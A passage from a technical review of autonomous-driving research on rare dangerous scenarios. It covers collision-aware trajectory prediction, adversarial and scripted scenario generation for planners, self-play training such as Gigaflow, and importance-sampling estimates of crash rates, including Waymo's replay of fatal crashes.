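Stoler and colleagues aimed their retraining directly at collisions. Still keeping the top-scoring fifth of scenes for testing, they made three changes to the training:

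1. They multiplied each road user's loss by its SafeShift score.
2. They gave the predictor an additional input, a version of the score calculated from the history alone.
3. They added a collision loss, which trains the predictor to give the most confidence to the path that hits the fewest other road users' recorded paths.

The table shows the effect on MTR in the held-back dangerous scenes, with the same collision rate as before.

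| Training | Collision rate | Change | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.100 | | 0.74 m |
| Score as weight and input | 0.103 | +3% | 0.74 m |
| Collision loss only | 0.093 | −7% | 0.88 m |
| All three changes | 0.086 | −14% | 0.89 m |

Using the score without the collision loss put more emphasis on the riskier of the ordinary scenes, but this did not prepare MTR for the riskiest ones. The 3% rise is small and, without figures for the variation between runs, could be chance. Because the weight and the input changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The score did seem useful alongside the collision loss, where adding it reduced the collision rate from 0.093 to 0.086.

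MTR's predictions had fewer collisions but were less accurate. Its average displacement error rose by 20%, and its mean average precision, which takes the predictor's confidence into account, fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Stoler and colleagues suggest that the collision loss conflicts with MTR's original training, which favours the path closest to the recorded one. They found no such conflict in A-VRNN, a simpler predictor. Its collision rate fell by 6%, from 0.099 to 0.093, and its average displacement error fell from 2.13 to 1.91 metres. A-VRNN was much less accurate to begin with, so it had more room to improve on both measures.

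Even after retraining, MTR's paths hit other road users' paths five times as often as the recorded paths did (0.086 against 0.017).

### When a model's own errors define the tail

GALTraj trains on scenes with large prediction errors, and AMD and SAIL test on them. Training on these scenes targets the predictor's weaknesses, but GALTraj can also generate more examples of faulty tracks and unforeseeable movements.

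A test made up of an older model's failures gives a new method a built-in advantage. Suppose two predictors are equally good overall but fail on different scenes. The second will look far better on the 1% of scenes that the first gets most wrong, and the first will look better if the test is made up of the second's failures.

Comparing each predictor's own worst errors is fairer, and the GALTraj experiment does this with the 99.9th-percentile error. GALTraj reduced that error by 28%, almost the same as its 29% reduction on the predefined hardest 1% of scenes. Resampling reduced it by 5%, compared with 11% on the predefined scenes. Retraining only the output stage reduced the error on the predefined scenes by 7% but left the 99.9th percentile unchanged, which suggests that new failures replaced the old ones.

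*SAIL* includes a similar test with 6-second forecasts and five predicted paths. On each model's own worst 1% of cases, SAIL's final error was 17.2 metres, 8% lower than the best competing model's 18.8 metres. This reduction is not directly comparable with the 28.8% figure because the competing models and forecast length were different.

*Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (Rao, Wang and colleagues) proposes replacing error-based labels with a "tail index" that combines measures of how irregularly a road user moves with measures of collision risk. The predictor uses this index when it makes a forecast, so the index can reflect only what has already happened and cannot flag in advance a car that drives normally and then suddenly swerves.

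Prediction error is also a poor guide to danger. According to *SAIL*, the 5% of nuScenes scenes with the largest errors and the 5% with the highest collision risk shared only 1.4% of their combined members. Two random selections of that size would share about 2.6%. For the top 10% and 20%, the overlap was almost exactly what chance would produce. SAIL's risk formula may partly explain this, since it gives high scores to ordinary oncoming traffic. But if error and danger are this weakly related, a predictor can improve greatly on the scenes that are hardest to predict without improving on the most dangerous ones.

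SAIL's results on risky scenes are consistent with this. Its final error on 6-second predictions was 9% lower than that of an earlier predictor, Q-EANet, on the riskiest 1% of scenes and 11% lower on all data, so the improvement was no larger on risky scenes.

### Whether better forecasts make driving safer

A smaller displacement error does not necessarily help the planner, because the direction of an error matters as well as its size. If the ego vehicle is about to pass a cyclist, a forecast that places the cyclist a metre too close to the kerb may lead the planner to leave too little room. An error of a metre the other way gives the same displacement error but only makes the planner leave more room than necessary. SafeShift's retraining of MTR reduced predicted collisions but increased displacement error, which shows that the two goals can conflict.

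Scoring only the closest path also overstates how useful the predictions are to a planner. On all of nuScenes, *SAIL* reports a final error over 6 seconds of 6.45 metres for a single path, 2.42 for the closest of five and 1.99 for the closest of ten. In the comparison by collision risk, where the model apparently produced 25 paths, the error was 0.88 metres. The closest path can only be identified afterwards, so a planner has to rely on the paths' probabilities or leave room for many paths at once. Leaving room for all 25 could make the vehicle stop for no reason.

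A lower rate of predicted collisions is not always an improvement. If another driver is about to run a red light, the predicted path should cross the ego vehicle's. The collision loss favours paths that avoid other road users, so it could lead the predictor to forecast that this driver will stop. The loss may remove a few correct warnings as well as false alarms in ordinary traffic, but Stoler and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

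Running the same planner in simulation, first with the original predictor and then with the retrained one, would show which effect is larger. None of the studies of AMD, SAIL, GALTraj, Den-TP and SafeShift reports such a test, and Park and colleagues mention motion planning only as a direction for future work.

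## Training on generated dangerous scenarios

Driving logs contain almost no crashes to upsample, so many developers generate dangerous scenes in simulation, as GALTraj did for predictors. Generators for planners also usually start from a recorded scene, but they change how the other vehicles move until the planner crashes.

### How STRIVE turns an ordinary scene into a crash

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE. STRIVE takes 8-second scenes from nuScenes, leaves the first 2 seconds as recorded and alters the other cars and trucks in the remaining 6.

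Moving those vehicles about freely would produce paths that no car could follow. STRIVE instead uses a learned traffic model, a network that compresses each vehicle's future movement into a short list of numbers (a code) and can expand any code back into a path. It also estimates how probable each code is, given the map and the first 2 seconds. Every expanded path obeys a simple physical model of a car. The search has six steps:

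1. Find the codes that reproduce what each vehicle did in the recording.
2. Expand the codes into paths and run the planner among them.
3. Adjust the ego vehicle's code until the traffic model's version of its path matches what the planner did. STRIVE cannot compute gradients through the planner itself, so this copy stands in for it.
4. Adjust the other vehicles' codes to bring one of them closer to the copy. Penalties discourage improbable codes, large departures from the recording, collisions among the other vehicles and driving off the road.
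5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. If the planner crashes, hold the other vehicles to their new paths and search for an ego path that avoids the crash. Discard the scene if the search finds none.

Nobody chooses the attacking vehicle in advance. Step 4 gives each vehicle a weight at each moment:

weight = exp(−distance to the ego vehicle) / the sum of the same quantity over all vehicles and moments

For two vehicles 1 metre and 5 metres from the planner's vehicle at a given moment, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the search concentrates on the nearer one. The same weights reduce the penalty for improbable codes, so the nearer vehicle incurs only 2% of the full penalty and the farther one 98%. Rempe and colleagues needed this reduction because their traffic model had learned from data without collisions, and a large penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the planner's. As a result, the traffic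 model constrains the attacking vehicle's behaviour least.

The team attacked a simple rule-based planner that follows lanes but cannot change them. The planner crashed in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the altered ones, and step 6 found an escape from 86.8% of the crashes in altered scenes. The team also compared STRIVE with a method that adjusted one attacker's acceleration without a traffic model, using an ego vehicle that replayed its recorded path. That method's attacker accelerated about twice as hard as STRIVE's (2.00 against 0.98 m/s²), and a smaller share of its crashes had an escape (73.4% against 83.5%).

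The search in step 6 may find an escape that is possible only with hindsight, because it already has the attacker's whole path and can slow the ego vehicle before there is any sign of danger.

### Tuning a planner on the crashes

Rempe and colleagues then used the generated scenes to choose the rule-based planner's settings, such as its maximum speed and how it calculates the probability of a collision. The table gives the percentage of held-out scenes in which the planner collided with another vehicle.

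| How the team tuned the planner | Ordinary scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| On ordinary scenes | 4.6% | 68.6% |
| On ordinary and generated scenes together | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for danger, with a learned switch | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning a single group of settings on both generated and ordinary scenes reduced crashes in the generated ones but made the planner too aggressive in ordinary traffic, where its average acceleration rose from 1.96 to 2.29 m/s². The learned switch removed this conflict by recognising dangerous situations from the previous 2 seconds of traffic.

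The improvement on generated scenes is less certain than the percentages alone would suggest. The three figures match 24, 18 and 19 crashes in 35 scenes, so the test was probably small. The team also built the scenes to make the planner tuned on ordinary driving fail, which favors any other settings. Tests made up of an older predictor's failures have the same problem.

The crashes also helped diagnose a limitation that more training data would not have fixed. In most of the head-on and rear-end scenes, the planner crashed under every setting the team tried because it could not change lanes.

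### New attacks against the current planner

An attack designed for one version of a planner may no longer work after further training, so closed-loop adversarial training generates new attacks as the planner changes. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) made this practical by reducing the time needed for each scene. In the paper's tests, CAT took 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with about two and a half minutes for STRIVE.

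CAT selects an attack instead of searching for one. An ordinary predictor proposes 32 possible paths for one other vehicle, each with a probability. CAT compares them with the last five paths that the planner drove in the same scene and gives each proposal this score:

score = probability of the proposed path × the sum, over the planner's paths that it hits, of (probability of the planner's path × 0.99ᵏ)

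Here k is the time step of the collision, so earlier crashes count slightly more. Suppose the planner's five paths are equally likely. Without the time factor, an attacker path that has probability 0.3 and hits one of them scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. An attacker path that has probability 0.1 and hits four scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so CAT chooses it. The attacker then follows that path without reacting, and the planner learns from the encounter by reinforcement learning.

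Zhang and colleagues used 400 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset for training and 100 for testing. The published algorithm generates an attack for every training episode. The crash rate in the table is the percentage of test scenes in which the ego vehicle hit another road user, and progress is the average share of the route completed. For the attacked scenes, CAT generated attacks against each planner after it had been trained.

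| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, attacked scenes | Progress, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Attacks from hand-written rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Fixed attacks on the recorded driver's path | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| CAT, attacks on the current planner | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The test on attacked scenes favours CAT, because the same method generated the attacks for training and testing. On ordinary scenes, which avoid that problem, CAT reduced crashes by a third with almost no loss of progress. *CAT* attributes its advantage over training on fixed attacks to updating the attacks continually. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that updating the attacks keeps the planner from overfitting to a fixed set of scenes.

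A later experiment, reported in *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller benefit. It used CAT as a baseline in a similar setup, with the same simulator and 480 scenes from the same dataset, 98 of them for testing. The paper also develops two additions. The first steers the generator towards attacks that an expert program can survive. The second predicts how likely the current planner is to fail in each stored scene, recorded or generated, and draws scenes in proportion to that probability. The chance of generating a new attack at the start of an episode rises from zero to 90% by halfway through training.

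| Training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Crashes, attacked scenes | Progress, ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 40.3% | 73.7% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 35.8% | 75.7% |
| Survivable attacks, drawn at random | 14.8% | 33.3% | 77.8% |
| Survivable attacks, drawn by a fixed difficulty measure | 14.7% | 35.5% | 74.5% |
| Survivable attacks, drawn by predicted failure | 11.8% | 31.4% | 79.3% |

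CAT reduced crashes in ordinary scenes by 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the original experiment. The results for recorded traffic alone varied by 2.7 points between runs, so the benefit may be even smaller. The difference between training with CAT and training on survivable attacks is also within the variation between runs. An expert program could survive 96% of the original generator's attacks, so there were few unsurvivable ones to remove. The expert also had access to everyone's future movements, so "survivable" is as generous a label here as it is in STRIVE.

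Sampling scenes by a fixed measure of complexity and risk worked no better than sampling them at random, and the planner made less progress. Sampling based on the planner's current weaknesses worked much better. This is some evidence against scoring scenes only once, before training, at least for a planner that is still improving quickly.

None of these planners drives well. Even the best crashed in more than a tenth of ordinary scenes lasting 9 seconds.

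### Implausible attackers and timid planners

*RCG* (2025) argues that CAT and a related method focus so heavily on near-collisions that the attacker often behaves unrealistically, since the easiest way to cause a collision may be to do something no driver would. *RCG* instead models attacks on the structure of real crashes. This should make the attackers more believable, but it also makes training depend on which kinds of crash have been recorded.

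Training on implausible or unavoidable attacks can make a planner too cautious. If every action ends in a crash, the penalty doesn't show which action was better, but the planner can still reduce its total penalty by staying away from other traffic or hardly moving. The hand-written attacks in *CAT* appear to have had this effect. Training on them reduced crashes in ordinary scenes by 22% compared with training on recorded traffic alone, but the planner also covered less of the route. After dividing the crash rate by progress, the reduction is only about 8%, compared with 32% for CAT's own attacks. This adjustment is rough because a crash also cuts progress short.

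Training on dangerous scenarios does not always make a planner too cautious. In the experiment by Mei and colleagues, CAT slightly increased progress in ordinary scenes. But *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) found that training two existing planners further on attacks made both safer and less efficient. An overly aggressive attacker also produced worse results, probably because its attacks were too difficult for the planner early in training.

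*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) tries to prevent this by comparing the planner with a reference planner under the same attack:

regret = reference planner's reward − current planner's reward

If both planners crash and receive −10, the regret is zero and the scene has little influence on training. If the reference planner instead escapes with a reward of 2, the regret is 12, and training gives that attack more weight. A separate constraint keeps the planner's behaviour in normal traffic close to what it was. However, a danger the reference planner cannot handle also produces little regret, even if a better planner could survive it.

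### Scripted scenes and simulated hard cases

Methods that alter recorded scenes can only use the roads and road users already in them, and CAT picks its attacks from a predictor's set of possible movements. A script can specify an event that isn't in the logs. Writing scripts by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models to write them. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model drafts each scenario in a formal notation for how distances, speeds and other quantities change over time. A program can then check whether a generated scene matches the description.

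The paper tests planners on scenes where failure is avoidable. A planner fails if it causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. A simple reactive planner failed in 8% of the generated scenes and 1% of the original ones. The results for learned planners depended heavily on details of the script. In 64 scenes with a braking car ahead, changing one constant raised Flow Planner's failure rate from 13% to 42% but Diffusion Planner's only from 8% to 11%. A developer who trains on such scenes therefore has to choose the constants as well as the events.

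Scripted scenes have had mixed results in training. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) trained a planner on pairs of paths, one better than the other, taken from natural driving and scripted dangers. With 500 scripted pairs, about 25% of the total, the planner improved on 31 of 54 scripts, little more than half, even though the test used new scenes from the same scripts. Another mix contained 1,500 natural pairs and 162 scripted ones, about 10% of the total. With that mix, uncomfortable driving in a sample of 30 ordinary scenes rose from zero to 23.3% soon after the scripted pairs entered training, but the planner had recovered by the end.

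*RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used far more simulated data, combining 47,553 samples from the CARLA simulator with 28,130 real ones from nuScenes, so 63% of the total was simulated. The simulated data covered 13 kinds of danger, such as pedestrians crossing unexpectedly and sudden cut-ins. It also had more turning than the real data (54% of samples against 11%), more night driving (41% against 12%) and more rain (52% against 20%).

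Their planner takes camera images as input, so it must also handle the difference between simulated and real images. Adding the simulated data to an older planner, VAD, reduced its displacement error in hard scenes by only about 1%. With a planner built on a language model that accepts images, simply mixing simulated and real data reduced the error from 1.03 to 0.91 metres. Xiao and colleagues then added the city and whether the scene was real to each prompt, and supplied the cameras' positions and settings. They report that the complete system reduced displacement error in hard scenes by 48% and the collision rate by 46%, while performance in routine scenes stayed about the same.

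The "hard" scenes in that comparison are common ones made difficult by conditions such as darkness and rain, so the figures do not measure how well the planner handles the 13 dangers. Some of the improvement may come from better perception at night rather than safer driving in dangerous situations. The test was also open-loop, so a collision means only that the planned path overlaps recorded traffic.

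### Self-play: learning from traffic without chosen scenarios

All these methods need either someone to decide what a dangerous scene should contain or an attacker that looks for crashes, but self-play needs neither. Every road user in the simulation runs the same planner, and difficult situations arise when they get in each other's way. As the planner improves, so does the traffic around it, and the encounters become harder without anyone designing them. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum.

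The largest published example is Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which trained a planner in a simulator called Gigaflow. The simulator places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each one a destination. Road users earn reward for reaching their destinations and are penalised for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable driving. The weights on these rewards and penalties vary between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few will drive against the traffic. The planner cannot observe the other road users' weights or goals, so it has to cope with all these driving styles.

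Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. That is nearly 190 times the 447,000 hours of driving logs in Waymo's scaling study. At the published price of under $5 per million kilometres, the training would cost less than $8,000. It used no recorded human driving or scripted scenes.

Without further training, the planner outperformed the best earlier specialised planners on three closed-loop benchmarks:

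- **CARLA**, which has hand-designed events based on a US typology of situations before crashes. The planner scored between 92 and 99 out of 100 on three sets of routes.
- **nuPlan**, where it collided in 15 of 1,118 scenes taken from real driving. The team judged nine of these collisions unavoidable because of sensor noise or faulty starting positions. In the other six, a simulated pedestrian walked into the vehicle or another vehicle broke a traffic light rule.
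- **Waymax**, a simulator built on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes. The team considered only five of these both avoidable and the planner's fault.

The team itself made the judgements about fault. The planner also received exact information about the road and nearby traffic, except for errors already in the benchmark data.

In Gigaflow's own traffic, the planner drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite, for reference, a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the surrounding traffic was made up of copies of the same planner, with settings that put safety first, so the comparison is weak evidence of how safely the planner would drive among people.

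### What Gigaflow still selects

Gigaflow filters out uninformative experience. Most simulated traffic becomes routine as the planner improves, and the planner learns little from situations where future reward is already estimated accurately. For each moment, the system calculates the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. It discards the moment if the size of the advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest advantage sizes. If that average is 10, the system discards any moment with an advantage between −0.1 and 0.1.

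The filter removed about 80% of all moments, and more than 90% early in training. It made training 2.3 times faster, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that it also produced more robust planners. They describe it as a variant of prioritised experience replay, which Schaul and colleagues tested on Atari games. The filter differs from a danger score because it keeps anything surprising, including a manoeuvre that went better than expected.

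The team also added some dangerous behavior by hand. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The planner does not learn from the experience of these faulty drivers, but it has to avoid them.

Self-play shifts many of the developer's choices from scenes to rewards, and mistakes in the rewards can lead to bad driving. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained two smaller planners in a similar way on a map of Tartu in Estonia, using 630 and 57 simulated years of driving. The planners scored between 17 and 30 on the CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored above 90. The better planner had about as few collisions with other road users as Gigaflow's, but it lost points for running red lights, passing stop signs and taking wrong turns. In 16% of the red-light violations that the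 team inspected, the planner had learned to cross into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line, because the penalty applied only to crossing the line.

Planners trained in traffic made up of their own copies may also develop driving habits that people do not share. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that they can behave unpredictably and coordinate badly with human drivers, and uses a model of human driving to keep their behaviour closer to that of people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, combine self-play with a small amount of recorded driving. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, uses self-play in its driving system, but a separate safety layer checks the planner's proposed paths for collisions.

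### Whether planners need hand-picked extremes

The Gigaflow results show that a planner can handle many dangerous situations in simulation without training on selected or scripted scenes. The planner's CARLA score is the best evidence, because the planner had never encountered that benchmark's staged events. The score looks like stronger evidence of generalisation than the results of the adversarial experiments, which used the same kind of generator to create adversarial scenes for training and testing.

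Gigaflow discards most ordinary moments and deliberately includes erratic drivers, so its results do not show that all experience deserves equal weight. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) points out that replay, curricula and adversarial training differ mainly in their distribution of training scenes, and self-play also has one. The maps, rewards and random settings determine self-play's distribution, and Gigaflow's filter then shifts it towards situations the planner has not yet learned to predict.

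Scale may explain much of the difference. Mei and colleagues trained for a million steps of 0.1 seconds each, or about 28 hours of driving, which is roughly one three-millionth of Gigaflow's experience. A planner trained that briefly will meet few dangers unless developers add them. Gigaflow's planner needed between 90 million and 1.6 billion kilometres of driving to master many of its more complex skills. Deliberately adding dangerous scenarios may therefore matter most to developers who cannot simulate on that scale, for example because each scene requires realistic camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has begun to extend self-play to camera input, while *SimScale* (2025) describes self-play as limited by the resources that interaction requires and the realism of simulation.

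Self-play also cannot produce a danger that its simulator leaves out. Gigaflow contains vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and stationary obstacles, but no ladders falling off trucks. A developer who wants to train the planner on that event still has to add it by hand. To measure fairly how much such additions help, researchers could train the same planner twice with the same computing power, once on self-play alone and once with chosen extreme scenarios mixed in, and then test both versions on dangers missing from both training sets.

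## Estimating crash risk from tests that over-represent danger

Developers need to know how often a planner will crash on the road, but measuring this through ordinary driving takes too long. They can instead use tests that over-represent dangerous scenarios and apply importance weights to convert the results into a crash rate for ordinary traffic, provided they know how likely each scenario is in ordinary traffic.

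### How many miles it takes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving vehicles would have to drive to prove that they are as safe as people. Their benchmark was the US death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a vehicle's true rate is F deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which for small F is almost exactly e^(−F × n). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, a developer needs a death-free record so long that a vehicle with rate F would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

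e^(−F × n) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3.0 / F

When F is 1.09 per 100 million miles, n is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating a rate of this size to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require observing about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more frequent, so showing that their rate is below a limit takes far less driving. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.0/F comes to 3.9 million injury-free miles.

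The calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the vehicle. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, calls this unrealistic because no company would develop such a vehicle without first taking many precautions. It argues that we should instead ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. But strong claims are still hard to prove this way, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

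Simulation makes it practical to test over very long distances. Waymo reports tens of billions of simulated miles, more than the 8.8 billion in the RAND calculation. But a developer wants a new estimate for every version of the software, and simulated miles only help estimate crash rates if the simulated drivers make dangerous mistakes as often as real ones do. Importance sampling reduces the number of miles needed, but the simulated traffic must still be realistic.

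### Making crashes common and correcting for it

The importance weights are the same as in training, but here they correct a measurement. With p(x) and q(x) now the probabilities of an episode x in natural traffic and in the test, let c(x) be 1 if the planner crashes and 0 if it does not. After n episodes drawn from q:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum over i of c(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

variance of the estimate = (1/n) × [the average under q of (c(x) × p(x)/q(x))² − (true crash rate)²]

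Suppose a planner crashes in one of every million ordinary episodes. Under natural sampling, every weight is 1, and the relative error of the estimated crash rate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of crashes observed. Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes, or about 100 million episodes.

Now suppose the test raises the frequency of crashes to one in a hundred, and every crash has the same weight, 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. The developer sees 100 crashes in about 10,000 episodes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0001 / 10,000, or one in a million again. The error is still 10%, but the test takes only a ten-thousandth as many episodes.

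The full saving requires equal weights, so the test has to make every kind of crash more frequent by the same factor. But nobody knows in advance which kinds of crash the planner is prone to.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated traffic to come close to this ideal. The team, at the University of Michigan, included both Liu and Feng, who described the curse of rarity. Their method has five steps:

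1. Model ordinary traffic. Using recordings of human driving, the model gives each background vehicle a probability for every manoeuvre it could make in the next tenth of a second. There are 33 of these: 31 levels of braking or acceleration and a lane change to either side.
2. Find the critical moments. A separate calculation estimates the chance of a crash within about a second, erring on the high side, and picks out the vehicle and manoeuvre that pose the greatest threat.
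3. Remove all other moments from the training data, because they add only noise. This joins the critical moments into a short sequence, so the outcome of an episode bears directly on the decisions that led to it.
4. Train a network to choose the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre. Every other vehicle keeps driving naturally.
5. Test the planner in this traffic and multiply each crash by its importance weight.

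An episode's weight is the product of one ratio for each moment: the natural probability of what the driver did, divided by its probability in the test. When everyone is driving naturally, the ratio is 1. Suppose a driver at a critical moment would naturally cut in once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to one in two. If the driver cuts in, the ratio is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the driver stays in lane, it is 0.9999/0.5, or about 2. An episode in which the driver stays in lane at one such moment, then cuts in at the next and causes a crash, counts as about 2 × 0.0002 = 0.0004 of a crash.

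Feng and colleagues penalise the network for crashes with large weights, because these add most to the variance. The network can reduce the penalty by making those crashes more frequent, which lowers their weights. A network trained only to cause crashes would concentrate on the easiest ones.

The network learns from traffic in which the threatening vehicle makes its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time. In another version, the training data came from manoeuvres the network itself selected. Crashes became more frequent as training went on, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. Trained this way, a network can't learn that a manoeuvre leads to a crash if it never selects that manoeuvre.

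The table shows how many tests are needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. The figures for ordinary traffic on the two tracks are calculated, because nobody could drive that many laps.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
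| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre highway, the planner crashed in 0.32% of episodes with the trained traffic and 0.000016% with ordinary traffic, a 20,000-fold difference. The number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough.

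Feng and colleagues checked this result against 234 million episodes of ordinary simulated traffic. The weighted results matched it on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and their severity, within the precision of the comparison. But at the natural crash rate, that many episodes would contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but not the frequency of a type that accounts for one crash in fifty. The trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second planner without retraining.

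The track results need the most qualification. A real Lincoln running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove around two test tracks in Michigan among virtual vehicles. These tests used a simpler model of human driving because the full version would have required thousands of laps. The resulting crash rate therefore applies to simplified traffic, not to American roads. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not measure whether its sensors would detect real vehicles.

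### How the estimate can go wrong

As in training, weighting cannot make up for anything that q leaves out entirely. If half of a planner's one-in-a-million crash risk comes from a type of crash that the test never produces, the estimate will settle at one in two million. More testing will narrow the error bars around that estimate but won't correct it.

Producing that type of crash too rarely causes a different problem. If it occurs once in 100,000 test episodes, its weight is 0.0000005/0.00001 = 0.05, which is 500 times a typical weight of 0.0001. In a test of 10,000 episodes, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur at all, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If it occurs once, it adds 5 in a million to the estimate, which will then be more than five times too high. The estimate is correct on average over many such tests, but wrong in almost every individual test. The error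 bars also don't reflect this error in the 90% of cases where the crash doesn't appear, because a developer calculates them from the weights of the crashes that did occur.

Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. They say the method could include weather and other conditions, given enough data. Until it does, its estimates leave out crashes caused by things like a ladder on the road or a misread roadworks sign.

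Developers can look for missing crash types by comparing generated crashes with real ones. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) measures how far the mix of sixteen crash types produced by a generator called CrashSim departs from the mix in real crashes. It also compares how crashes unfold, from the driver's intention, through awareness of the risk and an emergency response, to the collision, and finds CrashSim closer to reality than competing generators. Developers can use such a comparison to find common human crashes that a generator leaves out, but not crashes that only a self-driving vehicle would have. A realistic mix of crashes also doesn't provide the natural probability of each one.

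Those natural probabilities are uncertain. The weight of a crash depends on how often people make a dangerous manoeuvre, and recordings contain few examples of it. If drivers cut in dangerously twice as often as the traffic model assumes, the planner's true rate of such crashes is twice the estimate, and running more tests does not correct the error. Errors also multiply over an episode. If the model's probabilities are 20% too low at three successive moments, the weight is about half what it should be (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

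### Why a pass rate is not a crash rate

Many tests leave out the weights and report only how many dangerous scenarios a planner completes without crashing, so the result depends on which scenarios the developer chose. Suppose a test has equal numbers of sudden cut-ins and of drivers running red lights. Planner A crashes in 1% of the cut-ins and 19% of the red-light cases, while planner B crashes in 5% of each. Overall, A crashes in 10% of the test scenarios and B in 5%. But if a cut-in like these happens every 10,000 miles and a red-light case only every million, A will crash about 1.2 times per million miles and B about 5 times.

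A small change to the scenarios can alter the pass rate. For example, changing one constant in the scripted braking scenes more than tripled Flow Planner's failure rate. Pass rates help developers find weaknesses and check whether a new version has fixed them, but estimating crashes per mile also requires knowing how often each scenario occurs in real driving.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests that put Waymo's system in situations that call for urgent braking or steering. The company estimates performance on the road separately, using "simulated deployments", which are based on recordings of public driving and include all kinds of interaction. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that neither simulation nor driving alone provides enough information to decide confidently that a vehicle is ready.

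### Replaying fatal crashes with Waymo's software

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) uses dangerous scenarios that nobody selected or invented for being difficult, which is an advantage over most other sets. It started from all 107 fatal crashes recorded between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its robotaxi service. An engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police records without knowing what the work was for. Seventy-two crashes remained after the team excluded cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles, roads Waymo had not mapped, or speed limits above 45 miles per hour.

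They then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software of February 2021. This gave 91 simulations, because in some crashes the software could take either driver's place. The team timed each vehicle's approach so that the two parties would collide if neither reacted. The other party never reacted, even if the real person had braked. The team ran each simulation five times and counted the worst result.

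In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected action had led to the crash. It avoided all 52 crashes and never needed to brake or steer urgently. The human initiators had mostly run red lights, turned across oncoming traffic or drifted out of their lanes, so the software could avoid most of these crashes simply by not making the same mistakes. By the 3.0 rule used for mileage, 52 successes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%, even if the 52 cases are a random sample.

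In the other 39 simulations, the software replaced the responder, the driver who had to deal with someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 crashes (82%) and made four less severe (10%). All four involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and the software reduced its impact speed by 19% to 66%. The remaining three crashes (8%) were unchanged. In these, another vehicle hit the responder from behind, twice at traffic lights and once on an open road.

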